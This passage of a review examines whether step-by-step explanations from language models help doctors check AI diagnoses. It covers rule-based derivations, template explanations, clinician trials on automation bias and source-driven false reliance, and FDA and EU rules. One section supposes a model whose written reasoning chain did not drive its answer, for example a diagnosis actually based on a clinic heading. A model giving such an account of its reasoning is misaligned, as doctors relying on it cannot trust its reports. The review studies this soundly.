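- **Rule 1:** If the patient is breathless on exertion, both legs are swollen and the natriuretic peptide is above 400, suspect heart failure.
- **Rule 2:** If heart failure is suspected and the ejection fraction is 40% or less, diagnose heart failure.

The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that leaves with each beat. Suppose her peptide is 900 and a new ultrasound finds an ejection fraction of 35%. A language model codes these findings, and the solver produces this derivation:

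| Step | Input | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breathless on the stairs, both legs swollen, peptide 900 | Rule 1 | Suspected heart failure |
| 2 | Suspected heart failure, ejection fraction 35% | Rule 2 | Heart failure |

The solver reached the diagnosis by exactly these steps, so the derivation is faithful to the decision. Removing any one of the four findings would prevent the diagnosis. Without the ultrasound, the solver would stop at "suspected heart failure", and the unmet condition in rule 2 would show which test was missing. ConfiDx explained such gaps correctly less than a quarter of the time.

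A probabilistic model can replace the rules when the evidence is less clear-cut. In the earlier example, multiplying the odds by the peptide's likelihood ratio raised the probability of heart failure from 30% to 68%. If the swelling has a likelihood ratio of 3, it raises the probability to 87%. The record of these multiplications is an exact account of the calculation. But the calculation treats the two findings as independent, so it will overstate the probability if they usually occur together.

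### Where a derivation can fail

The solver can reason correctly from a false finding. If the language model reads a peptide of 90 as 900, every later step is valid, but the notes don't support the diagnosis. The "Heart failure clinic" heading can't affect the solver directly, because neither rule mentions it, but it could lead the language model to code mild ankle discomfort as swelling. Checking is still easier than in a free-form chain, because a doctor has only four coded findings to compare with the notes.

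Incomplete rules are harder to notice. Many people with heart failure have a normal ejection fraction, and rule 2 would miss them all. Neither rule includes amlodipine as a possible cause of the swelling.

The review's own example has a similar gap. Its rules start from raised pressure inside the skull, blurred vision and nausea, use a clear CT scan to exclude bleeding, and lead to the diagnosis that the patient most likely has an ischaemic stroke. The same findings are typical of idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure with no visible cause, which the rules leave out. The derivation is faithful to the decision, but a doctor who trusted it could miss a condition that threatens the patient's sight.

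If a language model extracts the rules, a mistake in one rule can affect every patient it applies to. But a specialist can correct a rule once, while free-form explanations need checking for each patient.

The review also proposes a simpler design in which a language model turns the notes into a table and a decision tree classifies the patient. A small tree is easy to read as a set of rules, but random forests and XGBoost, which the review also suggests, combine many trees and are much harder to follow. Converting the notes into a table can also lose details that don't fit its columns, such as whether the woman started amlodipine before her legs swelled.

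### Writing the explanation from a template

A derivation still has to become text that a doctor or patient can read. *Explanatory argumentation in natural language for correct and incorrect medical diagnoses* (Molinet, Marro and colleagues, 2024) introduces a program that does this by filling in fixed sentences. Like the system of Marro and colleagues, it matches the symptoms in an examination case with the Human Phenotype Ontology. It also converts measurements into medical terms, so a temperature above 38 degrees becomes "fever".

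For the correct diagnosis, the template lists the matching symptoms, then frequent symptoms of the disease that the program couldn't find in the case. Most free-form chains would omit this second group. For a wrong diagnosis, the template lists the expected symptoms that the patient doesn't show.

The program starts from a list of answers already marked right or wrong instead of making the diagnosis itself, because it is meant to teach trainee doctors to explain those answers. Its explanations therefore can't show how anyone reached the diagnosis. But a developer could use similar templates to put a solver's derivation into words.

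Explanations written from a template can still contain extraction errors, although the template prevents invented mechanisms. For example, if the program fails to recognise "short of breath" as dyspnoea, the explanation will wrongly list dyspnoea among the missing symptoms.

Template sentences also tend to be stiff, so a developer may want a language model to rewrite them. The rewrite may depart from the derivation, for example by changing "suspected heart failure" to "heart failure" or adding a mechanism that no rule contains. A program could compare each claim in the new text with the recorded steps and restore the template's wording where they differ. Showing the original derivation beside the new text would also help.

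### Accuracy compared with free-form models

*Critique of impure reason* reports no tests of its two designs. It warns that systems based on graphs or decision trees may do worse in ambiguous or complex cases, which are common in practice.

Wang and colleagues compared a language model trained on graph-based explanations with logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Logistic regression adds up a weight for each diagnosis code in the patient's record and converts the total into a probability, so the weights explain each prediction exactly. After training on 1,000 visits, its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.70 for the language model. With 400 visits, both scored 0.67.

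When the researchers counted any probability above 50% as a prediction of disease, the language model trained on 1,000 visits was right 85% of the time and logistic regression 73%. A different cut-off might narrow that gap. Both methods worked from diagnosis codes, so the comparison doesn't include errors a language model might make when extracting findings from ordinary notes.

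## Whether clinicians can use the chain to catch errors

Even when each step of a chain has a source, someone has to check the chain, usually a doctor with little time. The four-step chain for the 74-year-old contains about eight claims. If finding each one in her notes or a reference work takes 30 seconds, checking the chain takes about four minutes.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with GPT-4 averaged 519 seconds per case and those without it averaged 565. Their reasoning scores were 76% and 74%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Four minutes of checking would take up almost half the time that physicians with GPT-4 spent on a case. GPT-4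 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial on treatment decisions, which Bokov and colleagues summarise, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer.

Doctors also defer to a program more often when its answers are hard to verify, according to research cited in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a good reason to make chains easier to check, but it doesn't show that doctors would then check them.

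### An experiment with radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of explanation formats. In the study, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists wrote each diagnosis in their own words and had no time limit.

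The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without a model. The others saw GPT-4's advice, including any errors, in one of three formats:

- **Single diagnosis (24 radiologists):** one diagnosis with little or no explanation, about 63 words long.
- **Ranked list (30 radiologists):** five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, about 209 words in total.
- **Step-by-step explanation (23 radiologists):** a chain of reasoning that led to one diagnosis, about 189 words long.

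| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Ranked list | 65% for the top diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Radiologists with the step-by-step explanation were also 7.2 points more accurate than those with a single diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than those with the list. Both differences were statistically significant, though the first only narrowly (P = 0.040). GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists.

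Part of the advantage may come from better advice, because GPT-4 diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a single diagnosis. About nine in ten radiologists got a case right when GPT-4 did, so the extra case could raise a group's accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the other two groups given advice. When they kept only cases in which the advice was equally good or bad in every format, the advantage disappeared. Accuracy was 94.0% with the step-by-step explanation, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% with no help. These percentages suggest that only eight cases remained, and GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of them,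 so the second analysis is weak evidence about whether clinicians can catch errors.

### What happened when GPT-4 was wrong

The next table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list, it counts only GPT-4's top suggestion.

| GPT-4's output | Single diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
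| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but the comparison with the single diagnosis doesn't, because radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with almost no explanation rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a full chain. The chain's advantage over the single diagnosis probably came from advice that was correct more often and that radiologists were more willing to follow.

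Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list may have done badly because five named diseases look like a complete set, which could discourage a doctor from thinking of a sixth. However, GPT-4's top suggestion was wrong in seven cases with the list, while its diagnosis was wrong in only four with the step-by-step format. The groups therefore hadn't all faced the same errors, and some of the list's errors may have been more convincing.

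In the step-by-step group (the second row of the table), a wrong explanation didn't make radiologists less likely to accept a right diagnosis. They were right to accept it, but they may have been judging the diagnosis from the images rather than checking the steps. If so, they could easily have missed an error like the mistaken kidney rule. The experiment didn't ask them to mark errors in the explanations.

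### Better decisions, more trust and better discrimination

An explanation can improve a doctor's decisions without making the doctor any better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Suppose a doctor follows correct advice 60% of the time and incorrect advice 20% of the time, and a persuasive explanation raises these rates to 80% and 40%. The doctor now trusts the model more, but the gap between the rates, a simple measure of how well the doctor tells the two kinds of advice apart, is still 40 percentage points.

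Whether the extra trust helps depends on how often the model is right. If the doctor is correct whenever they follow right advice or reject wrong advice, their accuracy rises from 64% to 76% with a model that is right in 80% of cases, but falls from 72% to 68% with one that is right in only 40%. With either model, the doctor catches 60% of its errors, down from 80%.

In the radiology experiment, the gap was roughly 60 points with either the step-by-step explanation or the single diagnosis, and much smaller with the list, but the radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful. Ratings can therefore fail to reflect large differences in how well clinicians tell correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. This is a reason to be cautious about the physicians' ratings that Afolabi and colleagues collected and about doctors' preference for explanations based on a knowledge graph.

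A poor explanation can also make clinicians distrust a model when it is right. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) describes a rare neurological case that Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed correctly and most of the human analysts got wrong. Gemini's reasoning was incoherent and didn't support the diagnosis with evidence. The study concludes that physicians are unlikely to adopt such a diagnosis in a high-risk case.

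### How often doctors accept wrong advice

Training doctors to be critical of AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

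| Recommendations | Diagnostic reasoning score | Correct top diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Without inserted errors | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| With errors in three of six cases | 73.3% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered the reasoning score by 14.0 points and the share of correct top diagnoses by 18.3 points, averaged over all six cases. Only three cases contained errors, so if the other three were unaffected, the loss in the cases with errors was about twice as large. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial varied whether the advice was correct but not how the model explained it, so it can't show whether a chain would have made the errors easier or harder to catch.

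*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and adding chain-of-thought reasoning didn't restore it.

Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* studied 42 orthopaedic physicians and found that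 the benefit of a model's help didn't differ significantly with seniority (P = .10), but the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, Google's medical dialogue system. The study concludes that cardiologists usually notice such errors and make fewer errors overall with AMIE's help. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out errors they missed.

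*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted a harmful error from an image-reading program in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. That is a percentage of all assisted readings, so the share of the program's errors that pathologists accepted could be much higher.

A model can also make the same mistake as the doctor. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, describes a study of pathologists who estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's estimate matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, it reinforced the error. An explanation chain for a shared mistake would give the doctor new reasons to believe it.

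### Source links and ontology codes

A link to a source should make an explanation easier to check, but it may also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw answers from a program called CORA, along with passages from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers.

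Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. How they responded to CORA depended strongly on whether they thought a source supported it:

| Situation | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician corrected a wrong answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
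| CORA was wrong, and the physician gave up a right answer | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

Physicians followed CORA's advice much more often when a source seemed to support it, whether the advice was right or wrong. They were no better at telling right advice from wrong in these cases. They followed right advice about 12 points more often than wrong advice, compared with 26 points when no source seemed supportive.

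This doesn't prove that the sources caused the extra trust. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. The study didn't test a version without sources, and the physician was right and CORA wrong in only 48 decisions.

Trusting a supportive source was also reasonable on average. CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the physicians who rated its sources found at least one supportive, and 65.8% of the other questions. The exceptions are hard to recognise because a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that makes the answer correct. The researchers highlighted relevant sentences, but expected physicians to finish the session in 20 to 30 minutes, less than two minutes per question.

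In the published counts, CORA and the physician were both wrong at the start 44 times, and no physician then reached the right answer. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the model's may help doctors keep a right answer, but it didn't help these physicians correct a wrong one when CORA was also wrong.

None of these studies compares the same explanation with and without ontology codes. The nearest result comes from research cited by Chanda and colleagues, in which citations raised people's stated trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. The participants weren't medical experts, and stated trust may not predict what a doctor does. But a SNOMED CT code could have a similar effect, since it looks authoritative and few doctors would look it up. A doctor would probably learn more from a sentence that states the link and names its source than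 from a code, though a program can use the code to find the link.

A better experiment would randomly pair right and wrong diagnoses with different kinds of support. Chanda and colleagues propose comparing answers that come with a source that proves them, a source that only matches their topic, a source that contradicts them, or no source. Adding a version with ontology codes would show whether grounding helps doctors catch errors or only reassures them.

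### When the chain did not drive the answer

Suppose the model diagnosed the 74-year-old with heart failure because of the "Heart failure clinic" heading, not because of the reasoning in its chain. Her doctor can still check whether the findings in the chain appear in her notes and support heart failure. If they do, the doctor has good reasons for the diagnosis, regardless of what led the model to it. Mathematicians similarly judge a proof by whether its steps are valid, not by how its author thought of it.

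This is a strong argument for showing doctors a chain even if it is unfaithful to the decision, but it has two limits. First, diagnostic evidence is rarely conclusive, so true and relevant findings can still support the wrong disease, and checking them won't reveal that the chain left something out, such as her amlodipine. Second, the chain is a poor guide to how the model will diagnose other patients. If the model bases its answer on the heading, it may diagnose heart failure in the next patient from that clinic, even if that patient's legs are swollen for a different reason.

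The main objection is that clinicians may be less likely to check a chain if they find it persuasive. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, some participants named fluent, plausible answers as a possible source of bias. Three recalled a case in which a model's output had nearly swayed them. Bokov and colleagues cite an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though they contained errors.

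The radiology experiment is the best evidence against this objection, because step-by-step explanations didn't make radiologists more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis than an answer alone did. But the experiment included only four wrong diagnoses with such explanations, all from a 2024 version of GPT-4. Newer models may make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. The radiologists could also judge each diagnosis directly from the images, which is easier than searching 200 notes to check a claim.

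A chain that did not determine the model's answer can still be useful, especially when the doctor knows the field and has the evidence at hand. But so far, the evidence that chains help doctors accept correct diagnoses is stronger than the evidence that they help doctors reject wrong ones.

### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, whether a doctor can check a recommendation helps determine whether the software is a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains the four criteria that exempt software must meet:

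1. It doesn't process or analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

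The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the patient data that the software uses, describing in plain language how they built and tested the software, and pointing out missing data. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

One of the FDA's examples comes close to requiring an explanation to be faithful to the decision. In it, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion partly because the doctor can't tell which key variables influenced the recommendation. By that standard, a chain that omits a decisive clinic heading would also be inadequate. But the guidance describes no test, such as deleting the heading, for whether the variables a program names are the ones that influenced its recommendation.

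A program for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also expects automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a program, to increase in urgent situations. The study of pathologists described in *What's the Difference?* found that time pressure weakened one form of this bias, in which AI advice that matches a pathologist's error reinforces it, but doctors still need time to read a chain before they can check it.

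A program that used the 74-year-old's symptoms and peptide result to suggest diagnoses to her doctor might qualify for the exemption. If it also analysed her heart ultrasound, it would be a device, even if its explanation was good. It would also be a device if it gave its recommendations to her instead of her doctor.

The FDA generally expects exempt software to offer options instead of one specific diagnosis, although it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate. But in the radiology experiment, doctors followed wrong advice most often when they saw a ranked list of options.

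The European Union's AI Act has no exemption that depends on whether a doctor can review the reasoning. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, accuracy and human oversight among the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires developers to give users enough information to interpret the output, and to design systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias.

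Most of these duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that medical devices with AI will have to meet these requirements as well as the EU's existing device rules, though the European Commission can limit duplicated duties. In general, systems already on the market when the duties begin will have to meet them only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.
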